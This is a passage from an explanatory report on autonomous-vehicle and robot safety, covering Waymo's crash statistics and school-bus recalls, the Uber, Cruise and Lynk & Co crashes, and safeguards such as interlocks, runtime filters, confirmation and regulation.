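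Alpamayo 2 Super can now write these labels itself, which NVIDIA says could cut the work from months to days. On 8,000 clips, another NVIDIA model scored its labels 0.652 for similarity to experts' labels. The labelling software normally uses a recording of how the car moved after the event. If that is missing, the software can use a path predicted by Alpamayo 2 Super and treat it as what happened. The label then explains the model's own plan. If the model misread the road when making that plan, the label may give a plausible reason for the mistake, and a policy trained on it could learn both the mistake and the reason.

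## Has feedback from the road made robotaxis safer?

Retraining on a fleet's mistakes should make driverless cars safer, but only records from the road can show whether it does. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for them.

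### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rate per million miles, counting crashes regardless of fault, with the estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
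| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on only about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. Waymo does not compare deaths separately because its cars have not driven enough miles for a reliable result. The reduction also varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections instead of the expected 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes instead of 169, and this type now makes up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes.

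Waymo calculates the benchmark from police records of passenger-car crashes on ordinary streets in the counties where it operates, dividing the number of vehicles involved by the miles people drove there. People don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below it instead of 82%.

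Waymo also weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs. If Waymo drives three quarters of its miles in the centre and the rest in the suburbs, its benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 crashes per million miles, even if most human driving takes place in the suburbs.

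Waymo's researchers developed much of this method and published it in a peer-reviewed journal. Their study of the first 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and 11 crash types. Other researchers can check the crash counts against federal records but must rely on Waymo for the mileage.

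The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. Its researchers reviewed the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the reduction Waymo itself reports.

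The results differed greatly between cities. Waymo's rate for all police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that figure counts only injury crashes and uses the weighted benchmark.

Critics object to the benchmark. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than human drivers overall. Some drivers of the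 newer cars were still tired, drunk or distracted, however, so the study does not show how Waymo compares with an attentive driver.

Street types and passenger numbers also affect the comparison. TechSpot points out that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Weighting the benchmark by area may not remove this difference, because streets in the same area can have different limits. Waymo also drove nearly half its miles without passengers, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. That seems a good answer to the concern about empty cars, but not to the one about slow streets.

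### Has the rate fallen?

To show that feedback helps, we would need to see the crash rate fall as the fleet gains experience. A lower crash rate than human drivers' isn't enough, because a car could be much safer than they are from its first day and never improve. Three editions of Waymo's injury-crash figures allow a rough check of whether the rate has fallen.

| Miles up to | Total miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
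|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 0.71 | 3.90 | −82% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Each edition covers all driverless miles to date, so recent driving changes the average only slowly. Subtracting the December totals from the June totals gives the figures for the newer miles alone. In the four cities that appear in both editions, the published rates imply about 122 injury crashes in the first 170.7 million miles and 54 in the next 92 million. The rate fell by about 18%, from 0.71 to 0.59 crashes per million miles.

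A drop of this size could easily be due to chance. The real improvement may be somewhat larger, because a larger share of the new miles was in Los Angeles, where Waymo's crash rate is highest. At each city's earlier rate, the new miles would have produced about 69 crashes instead of 54, but chance could explain that difference too.

The comparison with human drivers has barely changed since the first 7.1 million miles, when the reduction was 80%, but the method has changed. The revisions listed in Waymo (2025) include a broader count of injury crashes and the weighting by area, both introduced in October 2024. The fleet has also expanded into new cities, so a steady rate could hide improvement on familiar streets.

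Waymo does not publish crash rates by software release, because dividing the miles into smaller groups would make the results less certain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% drop from a crash rate of 0.71, Waymo would need roughly 500 million miles before a software change and another 500 million after it. Its cars now drive about 50 million miles a quarter, so driving each 500 million would take two and a half years.

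Minor crashes are more common, so they should reveal a change sooner, but in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many of them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents involving US automated vehicles fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The new reporting rule could explain part of that fall, and the mileage is an estimate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found a downward trend for 2020 to 2024 that could be due to chance (p = 0.274). It divided incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone, which makes the result even harder to interpret.

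There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, but only weak evidence that they have become safer with experience. Even a clear fall in their crash rate would not prove that feedback was the cause, because better sensors or easier routes could also lower it.

### The school bus violations

These crash rates don't count cars that illegally pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, so Waymo's trouble with school buses is a useful separate test of whether feedback improves safety. Its cars repeatedly misread the situation in the same way, people reported it, and the company issued an update to correct it.

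Every US state prohibits drivers from passing a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Austin's school district then reported 19 violations since the start of the school year. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of them, the car drove past while a student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations.

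A car that had yielded to a bus could drive on because its software misinterpreted the car as being in the bus's way. The recall report, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), traces this error to features meant to keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses.

The recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. An update may therefore have introduced the fault, but the school year also began in August, so the cars would have started to meet many more school buses then.

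An automated judge can mistake such a drive for a success because the car moves off smoothly and hits nothing, just as it can mistake the delivery of a wrong cup for a success. The public evidence came from cameras on the buses, a television station and police citations.

Waymo finished installing an update on 17 November. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the company believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, but he gave no figures (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

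The school district disagreed that the problem was solved. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district counted at least five violations after Waymo assured it of a fix. Some of these may have happened before every car had the update, but Wilkins (2025), in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, cites at least one after 17 November.

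The district asked Waymo to suspend service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when it has proof that its cars are breaking a traffic law. Every violation that supplies evidence for the next update also puts children at risk. Waymo could have kept collecting data at other hours, or put safety drivers in the cars, while it tested the remedy.

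On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The cars stayed on the road, since they already had the new software.

### A correct question and a wrong answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, has published a preliminary account of a violation that occurred on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update. At about 7:55 on a clear morning in Austin, a bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction on a road without a central divider and was the first vehicle to stop.

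Three other cars then passed the bus. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car sent its remote assistance team the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

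The car had stopped correctly, and it was reasonable for it to ask for help when it was uncertain, but the agent's answer made its interpretation worse. An update that kept the software from concluding that the car was blocking the bus would not have prevented this violation, because the mistake came from the agent's answer. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered "No".

Like the robot with the letters to shred, the car could treat the answer as strong but uncertain evidence. If it had put the probability of active signals at 80%, and 5% of remote answers were wrong, the chance that the signals were active would still be 17% after the "No". Waiting might take half a minute, while driving past could kill a child. The car should therefore stay where it is, keep checking the lights and ask a second agent.

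A wrong answer could also cause harm later if a company used it as a training label. Checking the answer against the bus's camera footage first would expose the mistake.

Six vehicles passed the bus that morning, five of them with human drivers. Waymo's claim to do better than people around school buses may therefore be true, at least on this street. But one morning is little evidence of how often Waymo's cars or human drivers pass stopped school buses, and the law requires every driver to stop.

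The violations continued. The NTSB's account mentions another on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports one on 25 March. When the NTSB opened its investigation in January, School Bus Fleet wrote that a detailed report would take one to two years. The board listed the investigation as ongoing in April.

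### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the update was an adequate remedy. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it opened the query because most of the incidents it identified occurred after the remedy date. NHTSA also wants to establish what caused the later incidents. Opening a query does not mean the agency has found Waymo at fault or concluded that the remedy failed.

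The later incidents show that the update did not end the violations, but it may still have made them less frequent. Even at a lower rate, most of the incidents could have come after the update, because the faulty software was on the road for about three months, while nearly a year passed between the update and the query. Waymo's fleet was also driving more miles, and more people were probably looking for violations after the recall.

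Waymo has said that none of the reported Austin incidents involved a collision and that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. In response to the query, it told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The lack of collisions so far is reassuring, but a car that passes a school bus while a child is crossing relies on detecting the child in time.

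The absence of citations is better evidence of improvement. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and the query, excluding the summer break. By late November 2025, Austin had been averaging 1.5 violations a week, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025), and at that rate it would have recorded about 30 more. If cameras and police had caught violations as reliably as before, none in 20 weeks would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen to at most about a tenth of its earlier level.

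That condition is hard to check. A car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation if the bus has no working camera, nobody reviews the footage, or the police decide not to act. NHTSA may also know of violations that never led to a citation. Since the improvement dates from March, it may be due to a later change in the software, the routes or the remote assistance rather than the November 2025 update.

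### Data that would settle the question

There is no public count of how often Waymo's cars meet a school bus with active signals, so nobody outside the company can calculate a violation rate per encounter. To judge the remedy, investigators would need the following for each software release:

- the number of encounters with active school buses, by city and week
- the number in which the car failed to stop or moved off too early
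- the cause of each violation, such as a missed signal, the belief that the car was blocking the bus, or a wrong remote answer
- the number of questions to remote assistance about school buses, and how many of the answers were wrong

With these figures, a test could be quick. If the fleet had 2,000 such encounters a week, 15 weeks without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. Footage from the same buses could supply the violation rate for human drivers, which Waymo's comparison with them requires. Investigators could also run the new software on reconstructions of the recorded violations, though this would test only situations already caught on camera.

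Violations should be counted separately by cause because each cause needs a different remedy. The November update would have worked if cars no longer drove on because their software classified them as blocking the bus, even if wrong answers from remote staff were still sending cars past stopped buses. Violations caused by those answers would call for better staff training, a second opinion before a car moves, or a rule that no answer can override an extended stop arm.

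## What happens when a machine acts on a misreading, and what limits the harm?

Misreadings led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses, but no collisions were reported. Three other cars crashed, or made a crash worse, after misinterpreting a request or a scene. Each of these three kept receiving information that contradicted its interpretation, but was poorly designed to use that information.

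### The reading light and the headlights

On the night of 25 February 2026, a driver on a Chinese highway asked a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric SUV, to turn off the reading light. According to Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026), the headlights went out as well. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* reports that when the driver asked the car to turn them back on, it replied that the "operation could not be completed". The car then hit a guardrail. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported no injuries.

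The voice system had apparently taken a request to turn off the reading lights as a request to turn off all the car's lights. Owners of other brands then tested their own cars. Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, reports that most cars blocked explicit commands to turn off the headlights, but some models accepted a vague command about "all lights". This suggests that the block was triggered by certain phrases and not by what the command would do.

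The driver noticed the mistake at once and gave very clear feedback by correcting it aloud. The reports don't explain why the car refused. It may have misunderstood the second request too, or understood it but been unable to carry it out. At 100 km/h, a driver who spends five seconds speaking and listening to a refusal travels about 140 metres in the dark.

The next day, Lynk & Co executive Mu Jun apologised and announced a software update. While the car is moving, drivers can now switch off the headlights only by hand. His statement, as Global Times quotes it, does not mention the failed attempts to switch the headlights back on. What is publicly known about the crash comes from the driver, a dashcam video and the company's confirmation, so the cause is less certain than in the other two cases, which were investigated in detail.

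### How Uber's car lost a pedestrian's path

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
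|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

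The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that the software assigned based on the object's class. For instance, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally assigned the goal of continuing along that lane. The software assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

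At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, Herzberg would have moved about four metres sideways between when the software first detected her and when it first classified her as a bicycle. A tracker that kept her earlier positions would have shown someone crossing the road, however it classified her. The car's software kept discarding those positions, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. To avoid her, the software had to work out which way she was moving, even if it could not tell whether she was a cyclist or a pedestrian.

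When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her during that time. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the braking limits Uber had set. Its design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually before hitting Herzberg at 39 mph.

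The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the lost path and the delay mattered. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from the collision point. It could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding Uber's limits, so the situation would not have counted as an emergency and the delay would not have applied. At 1.2 seconds, the car had about 22 metres left. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond and then slowed the car as hard as police calculated was possible on that road, it would have hit her at about 14 mph.

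The car was a modified Volvo, and Uber had also switched off its built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB gives her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes. The misreading was therefore only one of several causes, but it used up most of the time the car had to avoid the pedestrian.

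After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake up to the permitted maximum even when a collision is unavoidable. It also made Volvo's safety systems available while its own software was driving.

### How Cruise's car misread a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. An attentive human driver would probably have hit her too.

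The software then made a more serious misreading, recording a side impact although the woman had been in front of the car. It determined which side of the car had been hit from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that supplied this position could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the neighbouring lane.

A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop. For the supposed side impact, the software chose a milder response, which was to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrongly labelled, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. Exponent gives the following times from the first contact with the woman:

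- **1.8 seconds:** The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then began to pull over.
- **3.8 seconds:** The traction control system reacted because the woman's body was resisting the car's motion.
- **5.8 seconds:** The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which triggered an immediate stop.
- **8.8 seconds:** The car came to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

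The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the car's left-hand camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Luu writes in notes on the investigation that the car could have moved as much as 100 feet. It stopped dragging her sooner because of a second misreading. The software attributed the mismatch between the wheels to a faulty speed sensor, when one wheel was actually spinning on her leg.

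Better object recognition alone would not have prevented the dragging. The software had stopped consistently recognising the woman as a pedestrian, but after a collision it treated everything except vehicles as a pedestrian. Its mistake was misjudging her position. Exponent notes that an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

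People also failed to pass on what they knew. A contractor photographed a trail of blood that night, and by the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged her. In its first meetings with regulators, Cruise played or tried to play the full video without pointing out the dragging, and a poor internet connection disrupted several showings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

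Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead the regulators, but it did not interview the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and General Motors. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors'. Exponent also relied on data from Cruise, but its account of the car's movements is more reliable than Quinn Emanuel's account of people's intentions because Exponent could compare video with recordings from several sensors.

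### Types of misreading

These failures differ in what the machine got wrong, and so in what could have revealed the mistake.

| Misreading | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | A robot asked for the cup picks up the bowl | Comparing the object with the request before handing it over |
| Wrong scope | A request about the reading light also puts out the headlights | Checking for effects on things the user did not mention |
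| Wrong belief about the situation | A car treats a frontal collision as a side impact | Measurements that do not fit the belief |
| Outdated intention | A robot goes on heating a pan after the cook has decided to eat out | Checking that the user still wants the result |

A single crash can involve more than one misreading. Uber's software misidentified Herzberg and also wrongly predicted where she was going. The prediction error was the one that mattered, and identifying her correctly would have helped mainly by preserving the software's record of her path.

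An outdated intention differs from other misreadings because the robot's interpretation was once correct, so checking it against the original words would only confirm it. The robot needs newer evidence, such as the cook putting on a coat, or it has to ask.

Service robots have hurt people too, though the published accounts are much less detailed. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California, knocked over a toddler. Its maker said it had swerved to avoid the boy and he had run into it. At a chess tournament in Moscow in 2022, a robot arm gripped and broke a seven-year-old's finger. Chess officials said he had made his move before the robot had finished its own. In both cases, the robot apparently failed to adjust to a child who moved unexpectedly, but the explanations come from the maker and the organisers, not from an independent analysis of the robot's data. NHTSA's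 crash-reporting order covers automated cars but not household robots, so there is no comparable public record of incidents at home.

### When the request itself is dangerous

If the driver in China had actually asked the car to turn off its headlights, a voice system that understood the request perfectly would still have caused the crash. A robot therefore needs to judge whether an action is safe separately from working out what the user wants.

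Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025, tests this judgement. Generative models turned hospital injury reports and images of real scenes into test situations in which an action could do harm. A model's answer about whether the action is acceptable counts as correct if it matches people's judgement. For example, the question might be whether a robot should put a plastic container on a hot stove.

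The developers also gave the models written rules of conduct, called constitutions. Software drafted the rules from the data and then amended them to cover exceptions. A model using the best of these constitutions agreed with people 84.3% of the time, more often than when it used rules written by people or no rules. A second version of the benchmark, released later in 2025, added videos of developing hazards and questions about a robot's physical limits, such as how much weight it can safely lift.

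Judging a described situation is easier than noticing the danger in a real kitchen. The question about the container draws attention to the container and the stove, whereas a robot tidying the kitchen has to notice for itself that the stove is on. A model could therefore score well on written questions and still cause the accident. Too much caution is also a problem, because a robot that refuses to carry any knife cannot help with cooking.

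Some people will also mislead a robot on purpose, which is another reason not to rely on its judgement alone.

### Safeguards that do not rely on understanding

An interlock blocks an action under fixed conditions. Lynk & Co's fix is an interlock that prevents any spoken request from turning off the headlights while the car is moving, whether the system mishears the driver, widens the scope of a request or correctly understands a foolish one. It needs only the car's speed, which is much easier to determine than what the driver means.

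An interlock on the headlights covers only the headlights, however. If a spoken request could also switch off the windscreen wipers in heavy rain, that would need its own rule. Developers can find such cases by listing the equipment states that are dangerous at speed, instead of collecting sentences that might cause them. They also have to make these states easy to undo. Switching headlights on is almost never dangerous, so a car should accept that request in nearly any form.

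Physical controls let the driver bypass the voice system. Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) reports that the crash led experts to call for a return to physical controls for safety-related functions. Two weeks before the crash, China's industry ministry had published a draft standard requiring physical buttons for several essential functions, according to a summary on the same page that Caixin labels as AI-generated.

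Limits on speed and force reduce the harm from misreadings that nobody foresaw. The energy of an impact grows with the square of speed, so at 14 mph Uber's car would have carried about an eighth of the energy it had at 39 mph. A cap on force similarly limits the harm a robot arm can do while wiping someone's skin. Wang and colleagues restricted how far one request can change a setting, which limits the effect of a single misheard word. Several misheard words in a row could still add up, so the arm also needs an absolute limit on the setting.

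A car can limit its speed when it detects that its perception is impaired. In August 2026, Lynk & Co recalled several models because some of their lidar sensors might contain a damaged power chip. 凤凰网's *领克回应主动召回领克900等车型* (2026) reports that when the lidar fails, the car warns the driver and automatically caps its speed during assisted driving. A sensor failure triggers this cap, but misreading a scene with working sensors does not, so the car's ordinary speed has to leave some room for error.

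### Filtering actions while the machine runs

A fixed speed limit is either too slow for an empty corridor or too fast beside a person. A runtime filter adjusts the limit to the surroundings. It checks every command just before the motors receive it and changes the command if the result would be unsafe. One common type uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the robot is in a safe state and zero at the edge of safety. For a robot near a person who is standing still, a simple version is

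h = distance to the person − safety margin

permitted approach speed = α × h

With a margin of 0.5 metres and α set to 1 per second, a robot two metres away may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second. At 0.6 metres, the limit falls to 0.1 metres per second, and at the margin it reaches zero. If the policy requests a higher speed, the filter reduces it to the limit.

The filter can work without interpreting the instruction, but it needs the person's location. Dynamic Systems Lab's *Semantic Control for Robotics* describes a 2024 system that also accounts for what each object is and how likely it is to have moved since the robot last saw it. The group tested the system in simulation and on a real robot. This information lets a robot keep farther from a child than from a cardboard box, but it also makes the safeguard depend on interpretation again. If the robot mistook a child for a box and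 used a margin of 0.1 metres, it could approach at 0.5 metres per second from 0.6 metres away, five times as fast as it should. When the classification is doubtful, the filter should use the largest margin of any plausible class.

Cruise's crash shows the limit of this approach. A filter that kept the car away from tracked pedestrians would not have stopped the car, because the software was not tracking the woman underneath it. A cruder rule could have helped, such as a ban on driving off after any unexplained contact until a person has checked. That rule would have required only that the car detect a collision, which it did.

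### Confirming what cannot be undone

For irreversible acts, such as shredding letters, a misreading does so much harm that the rule for deciding when to ask nearly always favours asking. The wording of the question also matters. If the Lynk & Co car had asked "Turn off the lights?", the driver would probably have said yes, thinking of the reading light. "Turn off the headlights?" would have exposed the mistake because it names the effect of the action instead of repeating the request.

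Confirmation also becomes less effective with repetition, because a person who has approved 200 harmless actions may approve the next one without listening. It is better to keep it for a short list of irreversible acts and to build in delay where possible. For example, the robot could put the letters in a tray and shred them in the evening, which gives the user several hours to notice a mistake without having to answer any questions.

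Asking a person for confirmation does not catch a misreading that the person shares or cannot check. A remote assistant who sees a misleading camera view may approve the same mistake the car was about to make. In an emergency there is no time to ask, so the machine needs a safe default.

### Why stopping or pulling over can cause harm

A self-driving car in trouble usually defaults to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state in which a crash is as unlikely as the circumstances allow. Stopping in the lane is quick but leaves the car in the way of traffic. Pulling over takes longer and requires the car to understand its surroundings while something is already wrong.

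Cruise's software matched its response to the severity of a malfunction. If the malfunction was moderate, the car would pull over to a safe place at the side of the road. If the car lost its main driving functions entirely, it would stop quickly in its lane. This makes sense for faults in the car, because a car that can still drive well is safer out of traffic. After a collision, though, the safest response also depends on where the injured person is, and the software had that location wrong.

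Cruise recalled 950 units of its software. According to NHTSA (2023), the collision detection system may wrongly make the car move to the roadside after a crash, which can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Cruise said in a statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International that the car might pull over "instead of remaining stationary" when pulling over was not the right response.

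Staying still is not always right either. A car that stops on a railway crossing has to move, even after a minor collision, and so does one that is blocking a fire engine or is next to a burning vehicle. If a robot arm pins someone against a table, cutting its power or locking its joints may hold them there, and a gripper that froze around the boy's finger in Moscow would have kept squeezing it. A robot carrying a pan of boiling water may spill it by stopping too abruptly.

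Designers therefore need different safe responses for different situations, and the machine has to interpret the situation to choose between them. They can reduce the risk of a wrong choice by letting the machine choose the riskier response only on positive evidence. After a collision, the car would stay where it is unless it could establish both that staying was dangerous and that nobody was underneath. Cruise's software did roughly the reverse, since a missing or mistaken position was enough to set the car moving. Sensors under the car or a check by a remote assistant could supply the evidence, but the car would block traffic for longer after minor bumps.

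### Hazards without a fault

Traditional safety engineering looks for parts that break. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the crash trip, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to Cruise's crash. Both cars acted as designed, but on a wrong interpretation of their surroundings. Investigators wrote that Uber's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019).

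The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with this kind of hazard in road vehicles. It covers harm caused by inadequacies in the intended design or by foreseeable misuse, while a companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults. ISO 21448 classifies driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. A pedestrian crossing mid-block should have been a known hazard for Uber, while a pedestrian thrown from another car and caught underneath was probably unknown to Cruise. Developers try to reduce both known and unknown hazards, by changing the design to address the known ones and testing widely to discover the unknown ones.

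Nobody can count the unknown hazards, so a developer can never show that none remain. The standard therefore calls for an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The argument also depends on what happens after release, since an incident on the road may reveal a hazard that no test included.

ISO 13482 serves a similar purpose for robots that work near people. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants and machines that help people walk, and it lists wrong autonomous decisions among the hazards that a maker has to assess. ISO has since worked on a revision for service robots more generally. The 2014 text predates VLA models, and it is easier to apply to a robot with a fixed list of tasks than to one that accepts any instruction, because a maker can't assess the risk of every errand a user might think of. Limits on force, speed and reach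 are more manageable because they apply to all errands.

### Rules for machines that change after sale

A safety assessment describes a machine at one moment, but retraining can later change its behaviour. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, addresses this for robots but not for cars. If a system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function, the maker must involve an independent body in certifying it. The machine must also stay within its defined task and range of movement, and its software must keep records of safety-related decisions for a year.

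It is less clear how the phrase applies to a robot whose parameters stay fixed between updates, as in most of the systems described so far. Such a robot doesn't evolve by itself, although the fleet evolves with each release. Another provision may cover some of these releases. It applies when someone changes a machine after sale in a way its maker had not planned, and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk that then requires further protection. The person who made the change then takes on the maker's duties. A maker who plans regular retraining would have to include it in the original assessment.

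UN Regulation No. 156 requires car manufacturers in countries that apply it to have an audited process for software updates. They must check whether an update affects an approved function and, if it does, get the approval extended. In 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle rules took up a broader regulation for automated driving that would require manufacturers to present a structured safety argument, undergo an audit of their safety management and keep monitoring their cars in service. The United States does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own, and NHTSA relies largely on investigations and recalls if a safety defect appears later.

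A software recall often doesn't require a visit to a garage. It is valuable because it creates a public record of the defect, the number of vehicles and the remedy. This gives regulators something to check later, as NHTSA is now doing with Waymo's school bus remedy. Lynk & Co filed a formal recall for its damaged lidar chips, with production dates for each model and a free replacement. For the headlight problem, it sent out an update within about a day and, according to Caixin Global's summary, issued no formal recall.

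Industry insiders told Global Times that over-the-air updates can often fix such problems in real time. Speed mattered here because other drivers could have lost their headlights the same night. But a company can send the update first and file the recall afterwards, as Waymo did. Without a filing, outsiders cannot easily learn which cars had the fault, whether every car received the update, or whether anyone tested the requests to switch the lights back on.

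### Why every update needs fresh testing

A correction also changes how a machine acts in cases other than the one that prompted it. After Uber's change, its car would brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. This softens real impacts, but it also makes the car brake more violently on a false alarm, and a car following closely might then hit it from behind. A Cruise car that stays where it is after every contact cannot drag anyone, but it might stay on a railway crossing. The error behind Waymo's school bus recall likewise came from features meant to solve a different problem.

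Retraining a large network can alter any of its responses, so the side effects are harder to predict. Suppose the old version passes 970 of 1,000 test scenarios and the new one passes 985. The new version may have fixed 20 scenarios and broken five that used to work. If one of those five involves a pedestrian, the update may have made the car more dangerous despite its better score. Developers should therefore compare the versions scenario by scenario and examine each new failure.

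The tests also have to go beyond the recorded incident. For the headlights, repeating "turn off the reading light" would show only that the car now handles that sentence. A better set, run at several speeds, would include "turn everything off", the same request with a child shouting in the back, and a request to turn the lights on again. Each test would check the state of the headlights, however the voice system had interpreted the request.

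After a software update, a million safe miles driven with the old version are evidence only about the parts that stayed the same, and in a retrained network those parts are hard to identify. Safeguards outside the network also help here, because earlier tests of an unchanged interlock or force limit still count, provided the developer confirms that the new software cannot bypass it.

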